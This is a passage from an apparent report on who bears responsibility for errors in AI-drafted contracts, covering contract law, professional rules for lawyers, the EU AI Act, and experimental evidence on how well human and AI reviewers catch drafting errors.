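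Rectification can correct a false statement, but it rarely helps with an omission. If nobody discussed an exception to the cap for leaks of patient data, the court has no earlier agreement to restore.

A mistake can also make the whole contract void. If both sides shared the mistake, it must make performance impossible or essentially different from what they agreed. A weak liability clause does neither. If only one side was mistaken, the mistake must concern the terms themselves, and the other side must have known about it. In Hartog v Colin & Shields (1939), a seller offered hare skins at a price per pound instead of per piece, and the court refused to enforce the deal because the buyer must have realised the error. This would seldom help the hospital, which would have to prove what the supplier knew and, if it won, would have no contract.

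The closest decided case on automated contracting is probably Quoine v B2C2, from Singapore's Court of Appeal in 2020. After a fault on a cryptocurrency exchange, a trader's program sold at about 250 times the market price. The exchange reversed the trades and argued that the buyers had made a one-sided mistake. The court asked what the programmer knew when he wrote the software, found that he hadn't known of any such mistake, and held the exchange in breach of contract. That software followed fixed rules, but nobody writes a language model's clauses in advance, so a court would more likely ask what the people who used the draft knew.

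Some contract terms are unenforceable even if both parties signed them. The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977 bans limits on liability for death or injury caused by negligence, and it requires many other limits to be reasonable, including those in a business's standard terms. If the hospital signed the supplier's standard contract, it could challenge the £400,000 cap as unreasonable. This part of the Act probably wouldn't help if the hospital's own AI wrote the cap.

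Courts may also read a truly ambiguous term against the party that supplied it, under a rule called *contra proferentem*. The hospital's AI wrote the pump clause about "safety defects", so if a judge can't tell whether a faint screen counts as a defect, the judge could decide the point against the hospital. English courts now give the rule little weight in contracts negotiated between businesses of similar strength. It has more force against a company whose AI drafts terms for consumers, because the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires the court to prefer the meaning that favours the consumer.

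### How much checking lawyers owe

The usual starting point in the United States is Formal Opinion 512, which the American Bar Association issued in July 2024. It is advisory, and each state sets its own rules. Under the opinion, how much a lawyer needs to check depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who uses AI to summarise a large set of contracts needn't read every contract if the lawyer has already tested the tool by hand on a smaller set and found its summaries accurate. A tool built for legal work may also need less checking, particularly if the lawyer's experience with it gives good reason to rely on it.

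A critic writing in the National Law Review objects to that last allowance. The opinion calls these tools "a rapidly moving target", so experience with an earlier version may be a poor guide to the current one. This is a strong objection to relying on a general impression that the tool has worked so far, but a weaker one to the sample test, which a firm can repeat whenever the supplier changes the model. However, a test on summaries is no evidence that the same tool drafts well.

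States have chosen different standards. The Florida Bar's January 2024 opinion asks lawyers to review AI work much as they would review a paralegal's. California's legislature went further and passed SB 574, a bill that requires lawyers to take "reasonable steps" to verify the accuracy of everything produced with AI and to correct any false output, according to California Courts' *California lawmakers pass bill governing lawyers' use of AI* (2026). That would include contracts. Farella Braun + Martel's *SB 574 Advances* (2026) describes a stricter test for court papers, which requires a responsible attorney to have personally read and verified every citation.

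SB 574 also bars lawyers from delegating "the practice of law" to generative AI, and Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) covers the dispute over what "delegate" means. A broad reading could forbid lawyers from even asking AI for a first draft. The official summary in Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026) supports a narrower reading, describing a ban on "fully handing over core legal work". Under that reading, lawyers could use AI drafts that they check properly. The same announcement reported the signing of new AI laws on 30 September, and California laws signed in the autumn normally take effect on the following 1 January.

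California may also add a conduct rule. In June 2026, a State Bar of California committee released *Proposed Amendments to the Rules of Professional Conduct Related to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) for comment. One amendment would add a comment that a lawyer "must independently review, verify, and exercise professional judgment regarding any output". The words "any output" seem to rule out lighter review for a trusted tool, which would make the proposal stricter than Formal Opinion 512.

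The Solicitors Regulation Authority asks solicitors in England and Wales for human oversight and "a proportionate, risk-based approach", but sets no fixed amount of checking. It is concerned about false information in "court, or other, documents", so its notice extends beyond litigation, although nearly all the examples are court cases. It also warns in-house solicitors that their employer's AI tools may not have been designed for legal work.

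The SRA's *Effective supervision*, which the regulator updated in June 2026, gives more practical guidance. It requires "appropriate human review, scrutiny and professional judgement" of AI output, and its advice on supervising people suggests how much review might be appropriate. For high-risk work, the supervisor might need some awareness of every file. For standard, low-risk work, a small sample may be enough if it includes work that nobody asked the supervisor to look at. By analogy, a hospital's lawyer might check one in ten routine confidentiality letters but should read every page of the contract for patient records.

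Barristers got their own guidance in May 2026. It makes them personally responsible for any inaccuracy from AI and treats free tools as generally unsuitable for legal work, according to Legal Cheek's *Hands off ChatGPT* (2026). Taddia (2026) reports in *Treat Agentic AI With 'Absolute Caution,' BSB Guidance Warns* that the regulator advises "absolute caution" with AI agents.

None of these rules applies to a manager who uses a chatbot to draft a contract and signs it without asking a lawyer. The manager may answer to an employer, but has no professional regulator.

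### When the client sues the lawyer

To recover money from a lawyer who missed an error, the client has to show that a reasonably careful lawyer would have found it and that missing it caused a loss. The loss can be difficult to prove when the error is a missing clause, because the other side might have refused to accept the clause.

English courts deal with this by valuing the lost chance, following Allied Maples v Simmons & Simmons (1995), in which a buyer's solicitors had failed to secure protection in negotiations. Suppose the hospital's lawyer overlooked a missing exception for data leaks that would have been worth £2.6 million to the hospital, and the court puts the chance that the supplier would have agreed to it at 40%. The hospital would recover 0.4 × £2.6 million = £1.04 million from its lawyer and bear the other £1.56 million itself. If the lawyer is the hospital's own employee,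 there is usually nobody outside the hospital to recover from.

### Does the EU AI Act require human review?

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires human oversight only for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the makers of these systems to design them so that people can oversee them properly and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. Under Article 26, organisations that use these systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

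The list of high-risk uses doesn't include ordinary commercial drafting. Its entry on justice covers systems that help judges, and people in similar roles in out-of-court disputes, to research and apply the law, not tools that help a company's lawyer write a liability clause. Employers have more reason to check, because the list includes systems that make decisions affecting the terms of people's work. A tool that decides what to offer each worker may well be covered, though one that types agreed terms into an employment contract probably isn't.

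Under the Act as passed, these duties start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, to 2 December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses. Neither date affects ordinary commercial drafting. However, from 2 February 2025, a more general duty required companies that draft with AI to make sure that staff who use it understand it well enough. The Commission also proposed softening that duty.

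### Suing the maker of the model

A suit filed in California on 7 July 2026 could test whether an AI company must pay for a bad draft. *Business owner sues OpenAI over ChatGPT's allegedly faulty legal guidance* (Daily Journal, 2026) describes the complaint. The owner of a bridal design business says she used a premium ChatGPT subscription to write confidentiality agreements, which she sent to manufacturers. She alleges that the agreements were "incomplete, inconsistent, or insufficiently qualified" and left her designs less protected than she believed.

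The case, Craddock v. OpenAI, includes claims of misrepresentation, failure to warn and breach of consumer protection laws in California and Colorado. More unusually, the owner wants the court to hold OpenAI to contracts she asked ChatGPT to sign, promising to tell the truth and keep her information confidential. She made the request after questioning it about its truthfulness from midnight until 5 a.m., and it produced what it called a binding electronic signature. No ruling seems to have been reported by early December 2026.

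Robin Feldman, a law professor at UC Law San Francisco, told the Daily Journal that a court will have to consider whether the product was defective or the customer used it improperly, and whether any warnings were adequate. In consumer terms published in late 2024, OpenAI told users to check its output and limited its liability to $100 or a year's fees, whichever was higher. If the court enforced such a limit, a customer who paid $20 a month could recover up to $240. The owner may also have trouble proving her loss, because the reported allegations concern risk, delay and vulnerable designs, and don't include a claim that a manufacturer copied one.

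Conversations with a chatbot can become evidence, as they did in Fortis Advisors v. Krafton, another 2026 case involving ChatGPT and a contract, though not about drafting. According to the law firm Alston & Bird, a Delaware court quoted a chief executive's ChatGPT logs at length when it found that his company had deliberately breached an acquisition agreement. A contract reviewer's logs could be used the same way. If a lawyer asked a chatbot whether a liability cap was too low, was told it was, and approved the contract without telling the client, the log could be the client's strongest evidence against the lawyer.

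### Why false citations surface sooner than bad clauses

Courts have dealt with many invented citations but hardly any AI-drafted contracts. The contracts aren't necessarily better, because mistakes in court filings are easier to catch. A filing has an opponent who benefits from finding a mistake and a judge who may look up the authorities, and it usually takes minutes to discover that a case doesn't exist.

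In Leiske v. Kidd, a lawyer filed a brief in January 2026 with invented citations and quotations, and a Delaware judge had ruled on them by 1 July. According to the Delaware Corporate & Commercial Litigation Blog, the lawyer's corrected version removed quotation marks but kept some of the false law, and in it he blamed a paralegal's review. He had admitted that nobody verified the AI output before filing. The judge required affidavits from him and his firm about how they had used AI and what policies the firm had at the time.

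No judge reads a contract until there is a dispute. The other side's lawyers may read it closely, but they have little reason to mention an error that helps their client. A missing exception also can't be found by searching a database, and it causes no loss until the event it should have covered happens. The New Law Journal reports that the solicitors' regulator received 42 reports of possible AI misuse between July 2025 and July 2026. The regulator's open investigations concern false citations, supervision and confidentiality, which are mostly problems that somebody else can notice.

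A fictional but realistic case in the SRA's supervision guidance illustrates how long a drafting error can last. A firm's paralegals used a template to advise buyers on a housing developer's leases. The developer changed its lease terms, but nobody updated the template, and the paralegals didn't realise they were supposed to read the leases too. As a result, the firm gave wrong advice for more than five years.

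After such a delay, the client can also be too late to sue the lawyer. Suppose the hospital signs a badly drafted contract in 2027 and an outage exposes the error in 2035. In England, a claim that the law firm breached its own contract with the hospital normally expires after six years, in 2033. A negligence claim can last longer, until up to three years after the hospital could first have known about the problem, but it normally expires 15 years after the mistake, even if nobody has found it.

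### Can a signature put blame on the wrong person?

Rules that hold a human responsible for AI output assume that the human could have found the error, which is sometimes hardly true. Suppose a lawyer has to approve 30 AI drafts a week, each 40 pages long. In a 35-hour week, that leaves one minute and 45 seconds per page, with no time to read the negotiating emails or call an expert such as a pharmacist. If the lawyer misses an error, the managers who set the pace can blame the lawyer, because the record will show that a qualified person approved the text.

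The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Her 2019 paper of that name argues that when an automated system fails, blame tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even one who had little control over it. AI agents could make this worse for lawyers. Daily Journal's *California's proposed AI ethics rules have a blind spot for agentic AI* argues that a strict duty to verify is hard to meet when a tool works through many steps by itself, unless the lawyer gives up the time the tool was supposed to save.

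The best argument for naming a responsible reviewer is that people check more carefully when they expect to answer for the result. If nobody's name is on a draft, each reviewer at a hospital can assume that another has read the liability clause. A study published in 2000 by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick offers some experimental support. Students used an automated aid in a simulated flight task, and those who had to account for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors from trusting the aid too much. That result may not apply to lawyers reviewing forty-page contracts, though, and accountability would not help a lawyer notice a missing term if only the head of pharmacy knows the contract needs it.

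The reply therefore works only if the named person has a fair chance of finding the error. The SRA's guidance sets a similar condition for solicitors who supervise others, who should consider whether they are able "in practice" to exercise proper control over the work and whether they have the expertise to understand it. An organisation could apply the same test to anyone who approves an AI draft, and let that person refuse to sign without being punished for the delay. We would have to measure how much a careful reviewer finds, but 105 seconds per page is plainly too little time to exercise proper control.

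More specific signatures also help. When the hospital's executive signs "Reviewed and approved", she becomes responsible for forty pages that she knows only from a summary. If the privacy officer signs for the data schedule, the head of pharmacy for the service description, and the executive for the decision to accept the risks the other two report, each is responsible for something they could have checked.

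The organisation should also share the blame, because it decides how many drafts each person gets. Some rules already allow this. In Leiske, the judge pointed to a court rule that can make a law firm jointly responsible for its lawyers' violations. In the fictional lease case, the firm pays the £15,000 fine, not the paralegals who sent out the wrong advice.

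## How well do people find errors in AI drafts?

People who check AI output tend to miss many of its errors. In the experiments closest to contract review, reviewers missed from about a sixth to about three-quarters of the errors, depending heavily on the kind of error and what help they had.

No published experiment seems to have measured how many planted errors lawyers find in contracts drafted by a language model. The closest is a contest in which 20 experienced US lawyers and software from the company LawGeex reviewed the same five confidentiality agreements, with 153 paragraphs in all. Above the Law's *Study Confirms* (2018) reported in its headline that the software had won. Language models weren't drafting contracts in 2018, so the lawyers were checking work written by people. For now, a legal team that wants to know its own miss rate will have to plant errors in its own drafts, and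 everyone else has to reason from studies of doctors, crowdworkers and law students.

### Doctors checking AI-drafted messages

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted messages to patients and had physicians review them. The physicians caught only about a quarter to a third of the errors, according to *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). This is the most worrying result for lawyers because, like the physicians, they are busy professionals who read a fluent draft on a familiar subject and decide whether it can go out.

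Reviewing a contract differs from reviewing a message to a patient in ways that could make errors easier or harder to find. A lawyer may spend hours on one contract, while a doctor may get through many short messages in a day. But a forty-page contract has far more places where an error could occur, and many of its errors show up only when the reader compares two distant clauses.

The physicians caught omissions about as often as they caught factual errors. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), a paper about relying on legal AI, argues that a reviewer can find an omission only by redoing the work, because nothing in a draft points to what is absent. If that were always true, the physicians should have caught far fewer omissions than factual errors.

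One explanation is that a doctor who reads a patient's question already has a rough answer in mind, and notices when the draft leaves part of it out. A lawyer has the same advantage with a standard clause. For example, a lawyer who has negotiated many liability caps expects an exception for fraud. The argument in *From Process to Evidence* is much stronger for terms specific to one deal, such as a restoration time the parties settled by email, because a reviewer who never saw the email has no expectation to compare with the draft. Another explanation is that the physicians skimmed, and so missed most errors of both kinds.

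Omissions may be an even bigger problem for AI reviewers. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) tested AI systems on planted errors, and all seven errors that every system missed were omissions.

### Checking figures that an AI had extracted

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment on a much simpler task. They showed 2,784 crowdworkers ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Each table came with a statement such as "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI", and participants had to say whether it was correct. (A scope is a category of emissions, such as those from the electricity a company buys.) The researchers wrote the AI's answers themselves, so they controlled where the errors were. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong AI answer.

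Participants caught 82% of the errors in which the AI had confused two digits, and about 77% of those in which it had taken a real number from the wrong year or scope. When spotting the error required understanding the rules about which emissions count, they caught 31%, less than the 50% they would have caught by flipping a coin. The scored tables contained so few wrong values, however, that the 31% may come from a single table.

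The same division exists in contracts. A price that differs from the price schedule is like a confused digit, and most careful readers will find it. A definition of "Fees" that omits the support charge is like the rule-based errors, because every word may be accurate and the reader has to work out what follows from it. A reviewer's good record on the first kind is therefore weak evidence that they will find the second, which usually costs more. Lawyers understand contracts far better than crowdworkers understand emissions accounting, so they would probably do better than 31%. But a lawyer who has to judge whether a definition of "critical fault" covers a wrong dose has about as little relevant expertise as the crowdworkers had.

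Beck and colleagues also required some participants to type in the right value whenever they rejected the AI's. These participants rejected fewer values overall, so they accepted more wrong ones but also rejected fewer correct ones. A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate 10% of participants had no clear effect, but this is weak evidence about incentives in general because the sum was small and few people could win it. It also made no difference whether the AI's first three answers were all correct or all wrong.

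Participants' existing views of AI mattered more. About 1,200 of them had answered a survey on the subject a week earlier. Those with less favourable views caught more of the errors and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct values.

### Law students reviewing court files

A court can give a default judgment when the person being sued doesn't respond, which is common in debt cases. Nobody argues the other side, so court staff have to find any defects in the claim. The Los Angeles County court receives as many as 30,000 requests for default judgments from debt collectors each year. Its attorneys spend about four minutes on each request, and the files average 55 pages.

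In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) first audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment. In 4% of them, a major defect, such as a debt too old to sue over, should have prevented the judgment. In 10% the court should have awarded less, and 32% contained errors that the debt collector should have corrected before judgment was granted.

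The researchers then trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. The students had to decide whether each case met seven legal requirements. One group worked unaided, while the other had an AI assistant, built on GPT-4.1, that recommended a decision on each requirement and showed the supporting passages in the file.

Students with the assistant were 6.0% more accurate and 25.9% faster. Accuracy rose from about 88% to about 94%, so the share of wrong decisions fell by almost half.

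Accuracy mixes missed defects with false alarms, and the miss rate is more useful here. The detection rates for each requirement give these counts:

| Requirement | Defects | Caught unaided | Caught with the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment, and whether the claim is in time | 32 | 29 | 31 |
| Debtor's address | 19 | 13 | 12 |
| Amount requested matches the original claim | 18 | 11 | 17 |
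| Balance owed | 14 | 11 | 12 |
| Who has owned the debt | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 89 | 67 | 75 |

Unaided students missed 25% of the defects and assisted students missed 16%. Six of the eight extra defects that assisted students caught came from one requirement, a comparison of two amounts. The assistant did more to prevent false alarms than to prevent missed defects. About a third of the defects that unaided students reported were real, compared with about half of those that assisted students reported.

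Students caught most of the assistant's mistakes, but they also accepted some wrong recommendations on questions that unaided students had answered correctly. On average, students with the assistant were about one percentage point more accurate than the assistant alone, a difference that could be due to chance.

These miss rates are probably lower than a contract reviewer's would be, because the students knew exactly which seven things to look for, while a team reviewing a new contract has to work out much of its own list. The students were also reading documents from debt collectors, not AI drafts. Their handling of the AI's recommendations most resembles checking a draft, but that part of the study has the smallest numbers.

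### Trials that mostly measured speed

Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024), in *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, ran the first randomised trial of AI help with legal analysis in the summer of 2023. Sixty law students wrote a court complaint, a contract, part of an employee handbook and a memo to a client, each with or without GPT-4. On the contract, students with GPT-4 took 32% less time and scored 0.24 points higher on a four-point grading scale. On the other tasks they saved 12% to 24% of their time, and their grades changed by −0.07 to +0.17 points.

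The graders didn't know who had used AI, so the comparison is fair. The result suggests that drafting quickly with GPT-4 did no great damage to quality. But it doesn't show how well the students found GPT-4's errors, because each grade covers the whole document. A student could lose marks for overlooking an error and gain others for GPT-4's tidy structure.

Nielsen, Skylaki and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Better Lawyer*, tested two reading aids on 206 law students, who had to find particular text in legal complaints and judge their quality. AI highlighting of passages cut the time by 30% with no measured loss of quality. A one-sentence AI summary made no difference. Students with both aids were faster than those with neither but slower than those with only the highlighting. Two of the four researchers worked at Thomson Reuters, which sells legal software.

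Worledge and colleagues also mention a 2025 test in which four software lawyers used AI to check the licences on datasets. The lawyers saved a lot of time, but the researchers didn't quantify the change in accuracy. Trials since Choi and colleagues' have mostly confirmed that AI help makes legal work faster, and the default judgment study is unusual in counting the defects people caught.

### Automation bias

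Automation bias, or trusting a machine's output too readily, is probably the best-documented reason people miss AI errors. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI system was suggesting how to classify each image. The first ten suggestions were correct to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

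| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. A tool that is wrong on 12 of 40 images would be a poor product, so the experiment measures how people respond to bad advice, not how often they would receive it.

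Automation bias also affects what people look at. *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care* distinguishes following wrong advice from failing to act because the system gave no prompt. Some legal tools deliver a draft with a list of points for the lawyer to check. If the list mentions the liability cap and the governing law but not the clause on patient data, the lawyer may check the first two carefully and barely read the third. A lawyer with a forty-page contract to approve by Friday has a heavy workload, a complex task and a time limit, all of which make automation bias more likely, according to the same article. It also says that people can reduce the bias but can't reliably remove it.

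It can be hard to tell automation bias from sensible learning. In a small exercise by Fox and colleagues, a physician who co-wrote the paper took less than eight minutes to grade how much 24 facts mattered to patients' notes. The physician's grades differed from the AI's on 15 of the facts. After seeing the AI's grades and reasons for those 15, the physician changed five to match. One was a cough that the physician had first thought unimportant, but the patient also had calf symptoms, and the two together could mean a blood clot in the lungs.

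The reviewer was probably correcting a hasty judgement, but someone who simply deferred to the machine would have made the same changes. Having reviewers write down their own view before they see the machine's helps the team see who changed their mind and why.

### Fluent prose and short deadlines

Lawyers used to be able to take clumsy sentences and spelling mistakes as signs that a draft had been written carelessly. AI drafts have neither, even where their substance is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* says it is plausible that fluent, confident language worsens automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

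Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave management consultants a task that looked like ordinary consulting but that the AI handled badly. Lijo (2026) recounts in *Counting the Bandages* that consultants who had the AI finished faster than those without it but were 19 percentage points less likely to be right. The AI's prose may have persuaded them. They may also have thought that a task in an experiment wasn't worth much checking.

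Some evidence suggests that reviewers miss more errors when they have less time. In one sample of 92 requests for default judgment in Los Angeles, Worledge and colleagues found six with defects serious enough for rejection, but the court had rejected none of the six. Unaided students, who had up to ten minutes per case compared with about four at the court, caught eight of the 11 serious defects they saw. The extra time can't explain the whole gap, because the students also had a checklist and knew they would be scored.

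In the emissions experiment, the time people took barely correlated with their accuracy. But after Beck and colleagues adjusted for age, attitudes to AI and other differences, slower participants did catch more errors. Extra time probably helps most when reviewers already know what to look for.

### When errors become rare

As models improve, reviewers will find fewer errors, and people tend to miss things they rarely find. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In a 2005 experiment, Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had people search for tools in cluttered pictures that resembled baggage scans. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who keep finding nothing stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report a find. Radiologists reading mammograms showed a similar effect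 in a later experiment.

Nobody seems to have measured whether contract reviewers miss more errors when errors are rare, which is known as the prevalence effect. Reading a clause is slower and more deliberate than scanning a picture, so the effect could well be smaller than in image searches. But a lawyer who found nothing wrong in the last fifty AI drafts will very likely read the next one faster.

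### Better drafts and weaker checking

A better model could make contracts worse if reviewers paid less attention, but this is unlikely while the model is used for work it does well. Suppose 5% of clauses in a weaker model's drafts are defective and reviewers miss 30% of the defects. Then 0.05 × 0.30 = 1.5% of clauses are still defective when the contract is signed. If a better model gets only 1% of clauses wrong but reviewers miss 60% of the defects, the share falls to 0.01 × 0.60 = 0.6%. These rates are invented, as are the two other cases in the table.

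| For every 1,000 clauses | Defects | Caught | Get through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model, reviewers miss 30% | 50 | 35 | 15 |
| Better model, reviewers miss 60% | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| Better model, nobody reviews | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Better model on unfamiliar work, reviewers miss 60% | 50 | 20 | 30 |

With the better model, fewer defects reach the signed contract, even if nobody reads its drafts. But review now contributes much less, because reviewers find one defect in every 250 clauses they read, compared with one in about every 29 before. Given these figures, a manager may reasonably ask why the company still pays for review.

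The last row shows one reason to keep paying. Suppose the company starts using the better model for a kind of contract that the model handles badly, and the defect rate goes back up to 5%. The reviewers don't know this and keep reading as lightly as before, so 3% of clauses get through with a defect, twice as many as with the weaker model.

The smaller number of surviving defects in the second row also may not mean less harm, because the defects that a better model still makes may be the subtle ones. If each does 2.5 times as much harm on average as the old ones did, the total harm is unchanged (6 × 2.5 = 15). The same happens if cheap drafting leads the company to sign 2.5 times as many contracts.

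### How much checking is worth the time?

Lijo works out how much a sensible reviewer would check. Suppose a draft has a defect with probability q, and a reviewer who looks for a defect that is there takes κ minutes on average to find it. If the time to find it follows an exponential distribution, the chance of still having missed it after V minutes is e^(−V/κ). A defect takes R minutes to repair if the reviewer finds it, and costs c minutes of somebody's time later if not. The total expected cost of checking and its consequences, in minutes, is

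V + q[(1 − e^(−V/κ))R + e^(−V/κ)c].

The reviewer should stop when another minute of checking costs as much as it saves, which happens when

q e^(−V/κ) = κ/(c − R).

The left side is the share of drafts that go out with a defect, and the right side doesn't contain q. So when a model improves, a reviewer who follows this rule checks less, and the same share of drafts goes out with a defect. Quality starts to improve only when q falls below κ/(c − R), and at that point the reviewer should stop checking altogether. In Lijo's example, finding a defect takes 5 minutes, repairing it takes 10 and missing it loses 600, so the threshold is 5/590, or about 0.85%.

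Suppose a reviewer follows this rule and, when 5% of clauses are defective, lets 1.5% of all clauses through with a defect. If the defect rate fell to 3%, the reviewer would miss half of the defects, so defective clauses getting through would still make up 1.5% of the total. At 1%, the reviewer would stop reading. On this account, weaker attention can be a reasonable response to better drafts rather than laziness.

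But the rule gives good results only if the reviewer counts the full cost of a missed defect, which someone else usually bears. In the invented hospital's contract, the missing exception for data leaks would cost the hospital £2.6 million if a large leak happened. At a 1% chance of such a leak, the expected loss is £26,000, or 15,600 minutes of a lawyer's time at £100 an hour. With the same 5 and 10 minutes as before, the threshold is about 0.03%, so the hospital's lawyer should keep checking that clause until the model gets it wrong less than about once in 3,000 drafts. For a clause on how to send notices, the lawyer could reasonably stop much sooner.

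Trusting a model too much also does more harm than trusting it too little. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who thinks an error-prone model is ten times more reliable than it is saves about 12 minutes of review per task, but loses about 33 minutes overall once the harm from the extra missed defects is counted. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake loses 7 minutes. Lijo has tested the effect of over-trust only on an AI reviewer, which missed many more errors when told that the drafts were better than they were.

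More time won't help a reviewer who lacks the information to recognize a defect in a contract. For example, if only the head of pharmacy knows that the supplier promised allergy warnings, a lawyer won't notice that they are missing from the service description, even after another hour of reading.

### Which aids have evidence behind them

The best evidence is for showing quoted sources beside each statement. In the default judgment study, the assistant picked out relevant quotations and tables from the file, the software confirmed that each one appeared there, and the model then wrote a recommendation from them. A student could read the quotation next to the recommendation and open the page it came from. Errors fell by 47% to 62% on the four requirements that involved searching many pages for particular facts, although one of those four drops could be due to chance.

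That experiment had no group whose assistant gave recommendations without quotations, so it can't separate the effect of the quotations from the effect of a good assistant. Worledge and colleagues chose to use quotations because earlier studies had found that an AI's explanations of its reasoning can make people rely on wrong answers more, while evidence they can check makes them do so less. Lijo's formula also supports making drafts easier to check, because halving the time it takes to find a defect halves the number that get through, while a more accurate model mostly saves the reviewer time.

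In an AI-drafted contract, a tool could show the supplier's email beside the clause that promises to restore the service within four hours. This would help with false statements but not with omissions, because an omitted term has no clause to show the email beside. To expose omissions, the tool would have to list each point the parties agreed in the emails and show the matching clause, or a blank if there is none. The idea is sensible, but none of these experiments tested it on people.

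There is decent evidence that highlighting saves time, but little evidence that it helps people find errors. Before their trial with students, some of the same researchers studied two legally trained employees who checked AI-written summaries of complaints. One kind of highlighting cut the average check from 148 seconds to 83, and the employees said it made them trust the summaries more. Faster checks and greater trust are improvements only if the employees still caught the mistakes. Nielsen and colleagues also cite work outside law in which highlighting seemed to make people's work worse.

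Checklists probably help too. Worledge and colleagues suspect that the list of requirements was one reason even their unaided students rejected more bad cases than the court had. Everyone in the study had the list, so its effect is untested.

The emissions experiment suggests two easy changes. Lawyers should be able to flag a doubtful clause with one click and rewrite it later, because people report fewer problems when each report creates more work for them. Managers who can choose the reviewer should give the riskiest drafts to a colleague who is somewhat suspicious of AI, and accept a few more false alarms.

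## Can a second AI system do the checking?

A second AI system can do part of the checking. It finds many wrong statements at very low cost, but it often overlooks missing terms unless someone gives it a list of what the draft should contain. Even with a list, the systems that researchers tested in 2026 missed too much to be the only check on a contract where errors could cause serious harm.

### How companies set up AI reviewers

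In the simplest design, a large language model (LLM) reads the whole draft and answers an open question, such as "Are there any problems in this contract?" Engineers call a model in this role an LLM judge. This design needs no preparation and is probably how most people use a chatbot to check a contract.

A more careful design replaces the open question with a list of narrow ones. *ContractEval* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested 19 models on 102 real contracts, asking about 41 kinds of clause one at a time. The questions included when the contract took effect and whether it granted a licence. The model had to copy out the relevant passage or answer "no related clause".

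The best models scored about 0.64 out of 1 on a measure that penalises both missed clauses and irrelevant answers. Judging from the published scores, GPT-4.1 produced a passage for roughly a fifth of the questions where the contract had no relevant clause, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for about half. If the hospital's contract gives it no right to audit the supplier, for example, but the model quotes a clause about keeping financial records, a hurried lawyer may tick off the audit right and miss the omission. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones probably do better.

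An organisation with a playbook can have a model compare the contract with the playbook in both directions. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (2025) describes a version that first splits a template into its key concepts. The hospital's preferred liability clause might become three concepts: the cap is at least two years' fees, it doesn't apply to fraud, and it doesn't apply to leaks of patient data. The model checks whether the contract implies each concept, which exposes omissions. It then checks whether the template implies each clause of the contract, which exposes additions, such as a new right to suspend the service.

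Some systems only select which clauses a lawyer needs to see. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) describes one that handles routine revisions and sends doubtful ones to legal experts. The system is less reliable on small changes to budgets and milestone dates, which are often the changes in a redline that cost the most. Ordinary software that lists every changed number would be a cheap safeguard.

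Finally, a company can use several models. Majority voting keeps only the problems that most of the models find, which reduces false alarms. Pooling keeps every problem that any model finds, which reduces misses but gives the lawyer more to read. Models can also rank one another's work, as the three AI judges did in Narayanan and Singh's clause study.

### How many errors they find

The clearest test of pooling comes from psychology rather than law. Litvak planted ten errors in each of ten published papers and ran the papers through several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini and two commercial review tools. His first set of errors was too easy, so he had to delete text as well as insert mistakes to make the test hard enough. In one paper, he removed the sentence that explained how the researchers had calculated their main measure.

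The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found 71 of the 100 errors, and the weakest, a commercial tool called Reviewer3, found 30. All the systems together found 93, including 22 of the 29 that GPT-5.5 missed. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so a company that wants a second AI opinion should get it from a different model.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. One was a deleted statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions. Without it, a careful reader would wonder whether they had left out inconvenient results. A contract could similarly lack the supplier's usual promise that it has disclosed all past security breaches.

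Litvak didn't measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper. Some of the comments that didn't match a planted error must have identified real flaws, since published papers have those too, but nobody checked how many. If a lawyer needed two minutes to judge each of 51 comments on a contract, the AI's review would still take an hour and 42 minutes of the lawyer's time.

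A catch rate means little without the false alarm rate, because a reviewer that flags every contract will catch every defective one. In *Better Call CLAUSE*, researchers planted defects in more than 7,500 contracts and asked four models whether each contract had a problem. In one set, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 92% of the contracts from which the researchers had removed something the law required, but its other scores imply that it also flagged about 95% of the sound contracts. All four models were older, and most were small.

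A Japanese test comes closer to what a lawyer does with a contract from the other side. *XLaw-JP-27B* reports how AI models handled 93 clauses from government model contracts. Each model acted as a start-up's lawyer and, given one clause from the other party, had to list the risks, suggest negotiating points and rewrite the clause. The answer key had three to six points per clause, drawn from the official commentary.

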